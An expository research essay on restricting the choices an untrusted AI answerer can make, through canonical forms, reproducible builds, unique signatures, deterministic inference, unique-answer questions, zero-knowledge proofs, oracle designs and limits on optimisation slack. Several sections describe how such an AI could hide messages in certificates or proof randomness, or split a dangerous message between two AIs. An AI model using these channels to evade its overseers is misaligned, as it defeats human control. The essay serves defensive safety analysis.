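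Neuen and Schweitzer also designed hard networks, with no symmetries for the programs to exploit. The fastest program needed more than two hours for one with 1,296 points, and none of the five finished one with 1,344. They later proved, in *An exponential lower bound for Individualization-Refinement algorithms for Graph Isomorphism* (2017), that the whole method takes exponential time on some networks. The choice of program can also make a large difference. On a network from geometry with 1,302 points, Traces took five seconds, a program called Bliss took nearly three hours, and nauty did not finish within the time limit.

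An untrusted answerer could submit a hard network on purpose. If the asker sets a time limit and rejects any network that exceeds it, the answerer gains nothing it couldn't get by staying silent.

*Knowledge management in House of Graphs* (2026) describes a public database that uses nauty this way. Users submit networks, and the server itself computes and stores the canonical form. Many other definitions of a canonical form would have worked, but the database's developers picked nauty's because it is fast. This choice is nearly harmless because every candidate is the same network with its nodes numbered differently, whereas whoever chose a dictionary order could decide which valid answer was selected. People who want to compare results only have to use the same definition.

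The asker does have to trust the normalizer. McKay (2026), in *nauty & traces beta version 2.9.4b5*, announced a fix for faulty code that used certain Windows functions. A bug in a normalizer might give one network two standard forms, letting the answerer choose between them.

### What theory guarantees for networks

László Babai's quasipolynomial-time test can tell whether any two networks are the same, but such a test doesn't automatically provide a canonical form. A canonical form has to be computed from one network alone, and Babai's test built some of its helper structures from both networks at once. *Canonical Form for Graphs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Babai, 2019) outlines a replacement for that part of the test, which gives a canonical form, also in quasipolynomial time.

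Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026) have since improved the test in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*. For n points, the exponent in the running time grows like (log n)² instead of (log n)³. They treat canonical forms as a separate task. Babai noted in 2019 that an equally efficient canonical form had so far followed every new test, so one may follow this test too.

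*Canonical labelling of random regular graphs* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method that works for almost all networks in which every point has the same number of neighbors. Refinement alone makes no progress on these networks, because all the points look alike from the start.

The interactive proof that a matching of two networks is canonical needs an answerer willing to take part. A normalizer such as nauty needs only the answer, so it is usually simpler for an asker with ordinary networks.

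### Compiling the same source twice

Most people who use free software download a finished program instead of compiling it. Even if experts have read the source code, whoever compiled it could have added something. The Reproducible Builds project (2026) aims to make every build from the same source give an identical result, so that several independent parties can compile the source and compare their programs bit for bit.

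Most mismatches have innocent causes. Some programs record the date of the build or depend on the builder's time zone, and some packages include log files. The project's developers have a tool that deliberately makes the file system behave unpredictably, to expose programs that depend on details of its behavior.

Debian, a large Linux distribution, announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that new packages can no longer move toward the next release if nobody can reproduce them, and that existing packages may not become less reproducible. The block took effect on May 9, 2026, according to It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*.

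Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, distinguishes two ways of testing Debian's packages. One is a stress test, and the other uses a record of the original build conditions to try to reproduce the program that Debian distributes. Gevers concedes that some people call the second test easy, but argues that it answers the question users care about. The release team will also allow some exceptions.

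A build that matches today may not match in a few years. In a study that Reproducible Builds summarizes, Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 Android app versions that had once matched. They could still build 83 percent, and 94 percent of those matched. Missing components caused about three-quarters of the build failures.

Where exact matches are rare, a normalizer can help. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues found that two rebuilding tools exactly reproduced the published files of popular Python packages only 15.4 and 19.1 percent of the time. Their normalizer strips out differences that it classes as harmless. It judged 60.2 and 78.9 percent of the rebuilds to be equivalent to the published version, counting only those with equivalent source. Users then also have to trust the rules for what is harmless, because malware could hide in anything the normalizer ignores.

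If separate builds of a program match, the result didn't depend on who compiled it. An attacker would have to corrupt every party that rebuilds the program, or something they all share, such as the compiler. In 1984, Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor to the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, even though its own source code is clean. Everyone who used it would get the same corrupted program. David A. Wheeler's countermeasure is to rebuild the compiler from its source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile that source again, and check that the output matches the original compiler bit for bit.

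But even a match between unrelated compilers is no evidence that the source is safe. The attacker behind the xz backdoor, discovered in March 2024, put a malicious build script in the published source archive but not in the public development history. Anyone who rebuilt the program from the archive could have reproduced the backdoor perfectly. Likewise, if an untrusted AI chooses one of many valid programs, a reproducible build preserves that choice.

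### One encoding and one signature

Data formats also leave room for choice. Website certificates use ASN.1, and under its Basic Encoding Rules any byte except zero can stand for "true". That gives a sender 255 ways to write the same value, or almost eight bits of freedom. The Distinguished Encoding Rules allow only one of them and require every length to be written in its shortest form. A recipient can convert other encodings to this form or reject them. If somebody has signed the exact bytes, rejecting them is better, because converting them would invalidate the signature.

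Bitcoin had a problem because it accepted several forms of the same signature. A signature in its original scheme consists of two numbers, r and s. If (r, s) is valid, so is (r, n − s), where n is a public constant, and anyone can make this change without the secret key. The altered payment sends the same money to the same recipient. But Bitcoin computed each payment's ID from all its bytes, including the signature, so the altered payment got a new ID. A business that searched for the old ID could conclude that the payment had failed and send the money again.

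The exchange Mt. Gox blamed this flaw when it halted withdrawals in February 2014. Christian Decker and Roger Wattenhofer later estimated that the flaw could explain the loss of only a few hundred of the about 850,000 bitcoins that the exchange had reported missing. Bitcoin made strict encoding compulsory in 2015, and its standard software stopped relaying payments that used the larger of the two possible values of s. A 2017 upgrade left signatures out of the ID for payments that use its new format.

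These changes restrict outsiders, but the signer can still choose among many valid signatures, because each one depends on a secret number of about 256 bits. A dishonest wallet could try a few hundred secret numbers until the last eight bits of r matched eight bits of the owner's key. After 32 payments, anyone who knew the trick could read the whole 256-bit key from the public record.

Some signature schemes require the signer to compute the secret number from the private key and the message. An honest signer then always produces the same signature for a given message, but a checker without the private key can't tell whether the signer followed the rule.

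In a unique signature scheme, only one signature per message passes the check. RSA can work this way if the key is well formed and the rule for hashing messages involves no randomness. The signature is a number s such that dividing s^e by N leaves a remainder computed from the message. With toy values of e = 3, N = 33 and a remainder of 8, the only solution below 33 is s = 2. The checker must reject any s that is not below N, because otherwise 35 would also pass.

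BLS signatures are also unique. Drand, a public source of random numbers, derives each number from a BLS signature that several organizations produce together. The organizations can't try different signatures until they get a number they like, though enough of them could refuse to sign.

### Language models that repeat themselves

A language model that always picks the most likely next word should give the same answer every time, but often it doesn't. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A difference this small can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything after that word may change too.

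In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. The company wrote new versions of the main operations that keep the same order for any batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a small model then gave identical output in 1,000 runs, but the server processed about 61.5 percent less text in the same time.

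Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define inference as deterministic if, for a fixed model and setup, any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state get bit-identical scores for all candidate words at every position both runs reach. They tested the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, in four configurations. Three of the four matched in every comparison on a Llama model, but all four had mismatches in every type of test on a Gemma model. In one test, which compared scores computed word by word with scores computed from the whole text at once, two configurations matched in only 5 of 384 cases.

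Their own system, Vosti, produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Computer-checked proofs show that neither the server's scheduling nor its reuse of earlier results changes the scores. Vosti is faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than ordinary inference.

How much determinism slows inference depends on the method. *LLM-42* (2026) found that with the batch-invariant approach, adding one request that needed determinism cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56 percent. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the size and shape of the batches, and its throughput is 15 to 324 percent higher than that of batch-invariant inference. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists several methods for text models but reports no known method that has been evaluated for text-to-image models.

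Deterministic inference restricts the company that runs a model, because anyone with the same model and setup can repeat the request and detect a substituted answer. The asker should also fix the sampler's seed, since a company that can try a thousand seeds has about ten bits of choice over the answer.

Repeatability doesn't restrict the model. Suppose training has biased a model toward firm B. It will output "B alone" every time, and every rerun will confirm that output. By the worst-case measure, this is the most steering that three equally likely answers allow, and making the model less repeatable could reduce it.

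The first valid answer in dictionary order is also the same every time, but the asker can choose that order before the answerer has any influence. A language model's preference among valid answers comes from training and is stored in billions of numerical weights, and nobody can reliably find it by inspecting them. Qin and colleagues point out that determinism doesn't guarantee correctness either, because a system can meet their definition and still produce output that differs from what the model should compute.

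### Differences that a normalizer can't remove

A normalizer can merge two answers only if a program can determine that they are equivalent. This is easy for lists of roads, but no method can always decide whether two computer programs behave the same way. A normalizer can still remove comments, rename variables and standardize the layout of a program, but the answerer remains free to choose among programs that do the same thing by different steps.

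An asker could instead declare that certain differences don't matter. In gwern's example, the asker might treat MongoDB and PostgreSQL as interchangeable and have the normalizer replace either with a standard choice. The AI would then no longer choose the database, but every plan would be insecure if the standard choice were MongoDB. If the asker wants to preserve each plan's meaning, the normalizer can't treat the two databases as equivalent. It can still standardize the plan's wording, numbering and file formats, but the AI chooses the database.

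## Which useful questions have only one right answer?

A normalizer can't stop an AI from choosing the database, but an asker can stick to questions that leave no such choice. "What are the prime factors of 91?" has one right answer, 7 and 13, so an untrusted answerer can only give it or stay silent. Several other common types of question also have a single right answer:

| Question | Why only one answer is right | Where choice can return |
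|---|---|---|
| What are the prime factors of 91? | every number factors into primes in only one way | the order of the factors, unless the asker fixes it |
| Which key turns this text into this ciphertext? | a long enough text fits only one key | a text that is too short |
| Which a and b give a + b = 10 and a − b = 2? | there are as many independent equations as unknowns | an equation that repeats another |
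| How many assignments satisfy this formula? | a set has only one size | a count that nobody can check |
| What is the most the asker can buy? | only one number can be the largest | the purchase that reaches it |
| Which a and b with a + b = 10 make a² + b² smallest? | the function is strictly convex | rounding |
| Is this formula satisfiable? | "yes" and "no" can't both be right | the witness |

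In a strictly convex problem, the midpoint between two different answers scores better than the worse of the two. If two answers tied for best, their midpoint would beat both, so there can be only one best answer. In the table's example, the best answer is a = b = 5.

The best achievable value is unique even if many plans achieve it. In the earlier linear programming example, the asker can buy at most 10 units, but anywhere from 2 to 8 of them can come from firm A. Allowing near-optimal plans leaves even more choice.

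The asker has to know that an answer is unique without taking the answerer's word for it. A theorem guarantees that a whole number greater than 1 has only one set of prime factors. A linear system with as many equations as unknowns has exactly one solution if no equation follows from the others, which a program can check. But an assignment that satisfies a logical formula doesn't show that no other assignment does.

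Whether a decryption key is the only right answer depends on how much text the asker has. Suppose a cipher has 128-bit keys and scrambles text in 128-bit blocks, and the asker knows one block before and after encryption. There are about 2^128 wrong keys, and each has about a 1 in 2^128 chance of fitting, so on average one wrong key fits too. A second known block practically rules this out. But if the sender used a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, every text of that length has a key that produces it from the ciphertext, so an AI asked to crack the ciphertext could choose which message to return.

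### Questions with only one certificate

UP, short for unambiguous polynomial time, is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a fast checker accepts exactly one certificate if the answer is yes and none if it is no. It lies between P, the questions a fast program can answer without a certificate, and NP.

"Does 91 have a prime factor below 10?" is a question of this kind. The certificate is the full list of prime factors in order, 7 and 13. The same list proves that 91 has no prime factor below 5, so these questions are also in coUP, where every "no" has exactly one certificate. Even someone who reads the certificate sees nothing the answerer chose.

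Having only one answer doesn't make a question easy. Valiant and Vazirani showed that satisfiability stays about as hard when there is at most one solution. A proof in *OpenAI Math Collection* shows that no program can always determine whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, even when the equation is guaranteed to have at most one.

### Games with one value and many strategies

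In a mean-payoff game, two players move a token forever along the one-way links of a network. Each link has a number, and the player who controls the token's current point picks the next link. One player wants a low long-run average and the other wants a high one. Every starting point has a unique value, the average that results if both play perfectly, but there may be more than one best strategy. For example, a player choosing between a loop where every link is 3 and a loop that alternates between 2 and 4 will average 3 either way.

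A fast program can find the best reply to any given strategy, so it can confirm that a pair of strategies is optimal and compute the value from them. The pair is therefore a certificate, but a game may have many optimal pairs. In 1998, Marcin Jurdziński proved that questions such as "Is the value at least 3?" are in both UP and coUP. The unique certificate is the set of values of a modified game in which later payoffs count slightly less than earlier ones. Those values are the only solution to a set of equations.

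Nobody had a quasipolynomial method for mean-payoff games until October 2026, when OpenAI released several. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026), published at the same time, gave a more general method. A contraction is a function that brings any two points closer together, so it can have at most one fixed point, meaning a point that it leaves where it is. The algorithm encloses this point in a cube and repeatedly trims an eighth off every side. It also solves simple stochastic games, in which chance makes some of the moves.

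Parity games, a related type of game, have been solvable in quasipolynomial time since 2017. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2024) describes a version in which the points have whole-number weights and one player wins if the largest weight that keeps recurring is even. Engineers can use these games to determine whether a system meets a specification written in a certain logic, a useful question with a yes-or-no answer.

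With these methods, an asker can compute a game's values in quasipolynomial time without relying on an untrusted answerer. An approximation can determine the exact value. If a mean-payoff game has 100 points and whole-number weights, every value is a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. Any two different fractions of this kind are more than 1/10,000 apart, so an estimate within 1/20,000 of the true value leaves only one possibility.

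But an asker who learns only the values may be no closer to knowing how to play. Dorfman and Zwick (2026) proved in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that finding optimal strategies from the values is essentially as hard as solving the game from scratch. This holds even if the asker already has an optimal strategy for one player and needs one for the other. By contrast, someone who knows the shortest distance to every point on a map can quickly work out the routes.

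### Letting only the checker see the certificate

A yes-or-no answer can come with a certificate that carries a much longer message. To prove that a large odd number is not prime, an answerer can supply a smaller number that makes it fail a standard test. At least three-quarters of the smaller numbers will work. For a 1,024-bit number, the answerer can therefore choose from more than 2^1022 certificates, and that choice can encode 127 letters.

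The asker can remove this choice by showing the certificate only to the checker and releasing just the verdict, as Christiano's 2010 filter did for every question except the last. The checker then has to be safe against a certificate designed to attack it. It should also report at a fixed time and keep no log, because its running time could depend on which certificate it received.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a checker designed for hostile submissions. Their benchmark asks AIs to write Lean proofs or disproofs of 68 conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI works in a sealed container, and only its Lean source code passes to a second container with no network access. Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, so the checker compiles it in a sandbox with tight limits on what it can write, and reaches its verdict outside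 it. The checker rejects proofs that add axioms or change definitions. The setup is meant to catch cheating, and researchers can read the proofs, but an asker could use a similar one and release only "proved" or "disproved".

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a certificate exists without revealing anything else about it. *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (2026) lists cryptocurrencies, voting systems and proofs of software vulnerabilities among current uses. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that, given secure encryption, every "yes" answer to an NP question has such a proof.

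The standard example of a zero-knowledge proof is a proof that a network can be colored with three colors so that no two linked points match. The prover shuffles the three colors at random and seals each point's color in a digital envelope, which nobody can read or alter while it is sealed. The checker picks a random link, and the prover opens the envelopes at its two ends to show that the colors differ. They repeat this with a new shuffle each time.

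If the claim is false, at least one link always has matching colors. On a network with 100 links, each round has at least a 1 percent chance of exposing this, so the chance that a false claim survives 2,000 rounds is at most about two in a billion. The checker sees only two different random colors each round, so it learns nothing about the coloring.

This protects an honest prover's secret, but it doesn't stop a dishonest prover from sending a message. The prover seals each envelope with a random number and reveals that number when opening the envelope. If the numbers are 128 bits long, an AI could instead seal every envelope in a round with the same 128-bit piece of its message. Over 2,000 rounds, it could send 32 kilobytes.

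The asker can prevent this by putting a trusted program between the AI and the public. The program takes the certificate, adds its own random numbers, and carries out the zero-knowledge proof with anyone who wants to check. Outsiders can then confirm the verdict without trusting the program, and they see nothing that the AI chose.

### Answer lists fixed in advance

An asker can also fix a short list of permitted replies before consulting the AI. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls an AI restricted this way a low-bandwidth oracle. The list must not contain any reply that could help the AI escape. The asker can, for example, estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter replies.

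Even when a question has only one right answer, the AI may have some choice. Suppose someone asks which of 32 companies' shares will do best next week. There will be one right answer, but nobody can check it in time, so the AI can name any company or stay silent, which gives it about five bits of freedom. Armstrong and O'Rourke would reward the AI for how well its pick does, from 1 for the best company to 0 for the worst. Their method assumes that the AI cares about that reward and nothing that happens later.

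A short list of possible answers is safe only if the actions that follow from each answer are safe. In gwern's example, a list of just two databases would still include the harmful choice.

Several short answers can also be dangerous when combined. Suppose the asker is confident that any five-bit message is safe but needs a ten-bit answer. Two AIs could each supply five bits. But the asker has judged only the 32 possible halves, not the 1,024 ways to combine them, so the AIs could each send half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this arrangement safe only if the asker can verify and reward the first half before requesting the second. Prime factors meet this condition because the asker can check each one by division.

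### A probability as the only right answer

Many useful questions have no certain answer, but the probability of an answer may still be a single number. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues rely on this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would estimate how likely a statement Y is, given a statement X:

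P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) / P(X).

Once the data and the prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing any data) are fixed, this formula usually gives exactly one number. Bengio and colleagues consider this critical, because if several answers were equally correct, a hidden goal could decide which one the system gives. The formula doesn't give a single number when the condition has probability zero. For example, the probability that an ordinary die shows an even number, given that it shows a 7, is 0/0, so training can't penalize any answer. Bengio and colleagues would have the system reject such questions.

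*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally requires the right answer to be unique. Training must minimize a measure of error that is zero for the correct probabilities and positive for any others, and it must not reward the AI for the effects of its answers. A perfectly trained predictor could then give only the correct probabilities.

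Real training is imperfect, so the AI keeps some choice over its reply. If the asker tolerates errors of up to 0.01 and the AI reports probabilities to 16 binary digits, about 1,300 different replies are acceptable, which gives the AI about ten bits of choice. Rounding the reported probability to the nearest tenth would remove the choice about 80 percent of the time and leave one bit otherwise.

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are still unlikely, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their theorem limits the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor to at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share.

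To illustrate why R should be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a safety filter for a mental-health chatbot that must make 10,000 particular misjudgments to cause severe harm. If the misjudgments were independent and each had a 1 percent chance, the chance of all of them would be 10^-20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and a single flaw could cause all 10,000 misjudgments, so the true chance could be far higher. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice.

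The prior also affects the answer. If someone tosses an unfamiliar coin once and gets heads, the chance of heads on the next toss is 2/3 under one standard prior and 3/4 under another. Whoever picks the prior or the data can therefore influence which answer counts as correct. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberately engineered priors and datasets from their analysis.

### Predictions that change what they predict

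A forecast can have several correct values if publishing it affects the outcome. Suppose depositors withdraw their money when they read that a bank will probably fail. A forecast that gives a 95 percent chance of failure could then be correct, and so could one that gives a 5 percent chance. A forecast can also have no correct value, for example if drivers avoid a road whenever they read that it will be busy and crowd onto it otherwise.

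In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a token moves left or right at each step, and an AI publishes the chance that it will move right. Any published chance from 1/4 to 3/4 becomes the true chance, so every forecast in that range is perfectly accurate. Over 100 steps, an AI that always forecasts 3/4 will push the token an average of 50 places to the right, while one that always forecasts 1/4 will push it an average of 50 places to the left.

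The proposed solution is to ask the AI what would happen if a particular forecast were published. This question has one right answer for each forecast. A separate program then picks the forecast to publish according to explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. This takes the final choice away from the AI, but errors in the AI's estimates of harm could still affect the choice if the program relies on them.

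Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle instead predicts what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. An automatic system occasionally hides the forecast, waits for the outcome and rewards the AI for accuracy. The AI gets no reward when people read its forecast, so it has nothing to gain by influencing them.

They tested this on 26 fictional companies. If people saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the right counterfactual forecast was 6, but publishing it raised the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true exactly, because the profit changes by 0.6 for each change of 1 in the forecast. The function from forecast to profit is therefore a contraction, like the functions that Soleymani and Farina study. The counterfactual forecast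 is also unique, but it is less useful to an asker who intends to publish it.

The problem returns when an AI can choose how to word its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an AI rewarded for correct predictions might phrase an answer in a way that makes it come true.

### How AI benchmarks force a single answer

People who write tests for AI also want questions with one right answer, because a program can grade them. In FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, the answers are typically numbers or expressions such as x² − 5. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that the question writers discourage guessing by making some answers large or intricate, but that the tests don't check whether a model reached its answer for the right reasons. The format can still cover hard problems.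 Professors and postdocs designed FrontierMath's hardest problems as short research projects, and the system in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) solved 23 of the 48 that aren't public.

Even experts can fail to write questions with only one right answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions, and found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or physically impossible. Some questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one about metal fatigue depended on a maximum number of stress cycles, which the official answer assumed was ten million, although one million is equally standard. Three others described imaginary laws of physics too loosely to determine an answer.

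Yeadon and colleagues examined 237 solutions by three AI models, after removing the faulty questions they couldn't repair. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained an error in the reasoning. These errors may not matter to someone who needs only the answer, but they would to someone who plans to reuse the method.

Much of mathematics doesn't fit this format. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solving most open problems means proving a general statement, not finding a number or an object that a program can check. In their benchmark, a solver therefore has to decide whether each statement is true or false and prove it. One problem is to find the fewest colors needed to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. The answer was known to be 5, 6 or 7, so they turned it into three yes-or-no questions. *OpenAI Math Collection* includes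 a later proof that 5 colors aren't enough, which leaves 6 and 7.

Some of Erdős's problems were too vague to have a definite answer, and Bloom chose one precise version of each, usually the hardest. The benchmark leaves out work that nobody can state precisely in Lean, such as finding a fruitful question or a clearer explanation. Other benchmarks include open-ended tasks that have no single right answer. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes FrontierCS, a set of more than 100 computing problems with no known best solution, where a program scores each attempt from 0 to 100. Two very different solutions can get the same score, and the AI decides which one to submit.

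## How much freedom hides in ties and in answers that are merely good enough?

When a program can score answers, an asker can limit the AI's freedom by accepting only the best score. But several answers may tie for best. Proving that nothing better exists can also take too long, so many askers accept any answer that comes close. Slack is the margin by which an accepted answer may fall short of the best one.

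### Counting the plans within a margin

Suppose a plan has 100 independent parts. Each part can use a standard option that costs 1.00 or an alternative that costs 1.01. If the asker insists on the lowest cost, the only valid plan uses the standard option everywhere and costs 100.

A slack of 0.1 percent raises the limit to 100.1, which pays for ten alternatives at an extra 0.01 each. The answerer can use alternatives in any ten parts or fewer. If C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i parts out of 100, the number of valid plans is

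C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 10) ≈ 1.9 × 10^13,

which gives the answerer about 44 bits of freedom. A slack of 0.5 percent allows up to 50 alternatives. As many plans use fewer than 50 alternatives as use more than 50, so slightly over half of the 2^100 possible plans are valid, or about 99 bits.

| Slack | Alternatives allowed | Valid plans | Bits of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
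| 0.01% | 1 | 101 | 6.7 |
| 0.05% | 5 | 79 million | 26.2 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 19 trillion | 44.1 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 6.8 × 10^29 | 99.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 100 |

Larger plans leave more freedom at the same slack. With 1,000 parts, a slack of 0.1 percent allows 100 alternatives and gives the answerer about 465 bits of freedom.

If ten particular alternatives do harm only when combined, just one of the 19 trillion plans is harmful at a slack of 0.1 percent, but the answerer can submit it. At 0.09 percent, no valid plan contains all ten. A single dangerous choice, like the database in gwern's example, is possible at a slack of only 0.01 percent. An asker who knows which choices matter can therefore set the slack below the amount needed to change them.

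Requiring the lowest cost doesn't remove the answerer's freedom when options tie. If a plan involves 100 choices between two options that both cost 1.00, all 2^100 plans are optimal, and the answerer has 100 bits of freedom even if no plan above the minimum cost is accepted.

### Who gets paid when schedules nearly tie?

In American wholesale electricity markets, an operator collects offers from generators each day and uses a program to decide which will run the next day. Engineers call this problem unit commitment. The program minimizes total cost, and the schedule it finds also affects the hourly price that generators receive.

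In *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (1997), Johnson, Oren and Svoboda simulated a small market of 17 generators with data from a Californian utility. They found that schedules with almost the same total cost could pay individual generators very differently. A companion paper, Oren, Svoboda and Johnson's *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (1997), reports that the effect was especially bad for generators whose costs often set the price.

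Operators then used an approximate method. From 2005 on, they switched to mixed-integer programming, which can come closer to the optimum (Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson, 2018, *On MIP Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem*). *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, 2008) used offers from 276 generators in New England to test whether the switch would solve the problem. Varying one technical setting in the old method produced 11 schedules, all within 1.82 percent of the lowest cost. Compared with the optimal schedule, each one changed the earnings of between 109 and 141 generators.

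The newer method found five other schedules before it reached the optimal one. The first schedule cost only $398 more than the optimal $8.07 million, or about 0.005 percent, but it raised the price for one hour from $59.72 to $114.95 per megawatt-hour. Two generators had submitted identical offers, and only the optimal schedule of the six treated them alike.

Most operators make extra payments to generators that would otherwise run at a loss. In this simplified market, such payments removed nearly all the differences in earnings. They didn't remove them in a fuller model, where the program went through 38 schedules before it reached the optimum. Generators' earnings changed by an average of $0.04 per megawatt-hour under a schedule 0.13 percent short of the optimum, but by $0.26 under one only 0.001 percent short. Reducing the slack therefore doesn't reliably reduce the effect on individual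 generators.

These studies contain no accusations that an operator favored anyone. But an untrusted answerer with a stake in one generator could search the near-optimal schedules for the one that pays that generator the most. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018), in *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*, suggest that a generator that lost money because of the choice of schedule could call the operator's schedule "arbitrary and capricious", though nobody had yet made that argument in legal proceedings.

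Their follow-up, *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, gives an example with exact ties. Five cheap generators can each supply up to 25 megawatts at $10 per megawatt-hour. Five mid-priced ones must supply either exactly 25 megawatts at $15 or nothing. Demand is slightly above 225 megawatts. The cheapest schedule uses all the cheap generators, four of the mid-priced ones, and a tiny amount from an expensive generator that charges $25. The expensive generator sets the price for everyone, so the four mid-priced generators each make a $250 profit and the fifth makes nothing. Five schedules tie for the lowest cost, and whoever picks one decides which mid-priced generator goes unused.

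A different pricing rule greatly reduces how much that choice affects generators' profits. If the price calculation ignores the all-or-nothing limit, the price falls to $15, and a mid-priced generator makes no profit whether it runs or not. The researchers tested both rules on schedules within 0.1 percent of the best one. Under the usual rule, choosing a near-optimal schedule over the best one shifted money worth an average of 10.1 percent of total cost in a test system with 96 generators, and 0.80 percent in cases with about 1,000. The new rule cut these averages to 0.12 and 0.01 percent. An answerer could still choose the schedule to favor a generator for some other reason, such as its location, but it could hardly use that choice to enrich one.

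### How different can near-optimal plans be?

Energy planners study plans that cost slightly more than the cheapest one, because the cheapest may be politically impossible. Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, first found the cheapest fully renewable electricity system for Europe, at €246 billion a year. They then capped the cost slightly above that minimum and had the program make each technology as large or as small as possible.

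Spending an extra 0.5 percent was enough to add or remove about 200 gigawatts of onshore wind power. Europe could do without onshore wind for 4 percent more, offshore wind for 7.5 percent more, or solar panels for 10 percent more. It couldn't drop both kinds of wind at once, because even at 10 percent more it needed over 500 gigawatts of wind power in total. In a version that cut emissions by 95 percent, any one country could avoid any one technology for at most 5 percent more. An answerer could therefore keep wind turbines out of a favored country and still submit a plan that looks economical.

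Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, used a related model that also includes gas power. With a slack of 5 percent, they found these ranges:

| Technology | Least | Most |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 236 GW | 535 GW |
| Fixed solar panels | 184 GW | 1,290 GW |
| Solar panels that follow the sun | 0 GW | 964 GW |
| Gas turbines | 220 GW | 366 GW |
| Batteries | 0 GWh | 2,336 GWh |
| Hydrogen storage | 0 TWh | 164 TWh |

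A plan can't combine these extremes freely, because less of one technology usually means more of another. Hajikazemi and Steinke's method maps the possible combinations. It keeps one shape inside the set of near-optimal plans and another around it, and narrows the gap between them to at most 4 percent of each technology's range. This took 247 rounds, or about 27 hours of computing at the median times they report, because each round involved solving two problems about as hard as the original. An older method spent more than eight hours on a single step of round 94.

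Capacities in these models can vary continuously, so the number of bits depends on how finely the asker rounds them. If the asker rounds to the nearest gigawatt, a range of 400 gigawatts for onshore wind gives 8.6 bits. The ranges are more informative than the bit counts because they show what the answerer could change.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

An asker may also want an AI model that makes predictions. If the checker tests only accuracy, any model that scores well enough passes, even if equally accurate models make different predictions about the same individual. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity.

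Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models to diagnose medical images. Each combination of dataset and model design had 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of their final layer. In the main experiments, a statistical test could distinguish only two models from the best of their group. But the share of samples whose diagnosis depended on the choice of model ranged from 1.2 percent in one set of blood-cell images to 50 percent in one set of breast ultrasounds. Someone who picks one of the 50 models has 5.6 bits of choice, which they can use to change particular patients' results.

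Disagreement can also be moderate. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a tool that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether people will return to prison. They built 78 models of similar accuracy that used quite different scoring rules. Two randomly chosen models gave a randomly chosen person the same prediction 91 percent of the time, but for about 30 percent of people, at least one model disagreed with the others. Most of these people were close to the borderline between the two predictions.

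In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) warn that an interested party can steer decisions by choosing among equally accurate models. Among other remedies, they recommend that developers register in advance how they will choose a model.

When places are scarce, ties arise even without a model. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Allocation Multiplicity* that there are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 who are equally qualified, which gives whoever draws up the list 21.6 bits of freedom.

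### A ranked list of goals

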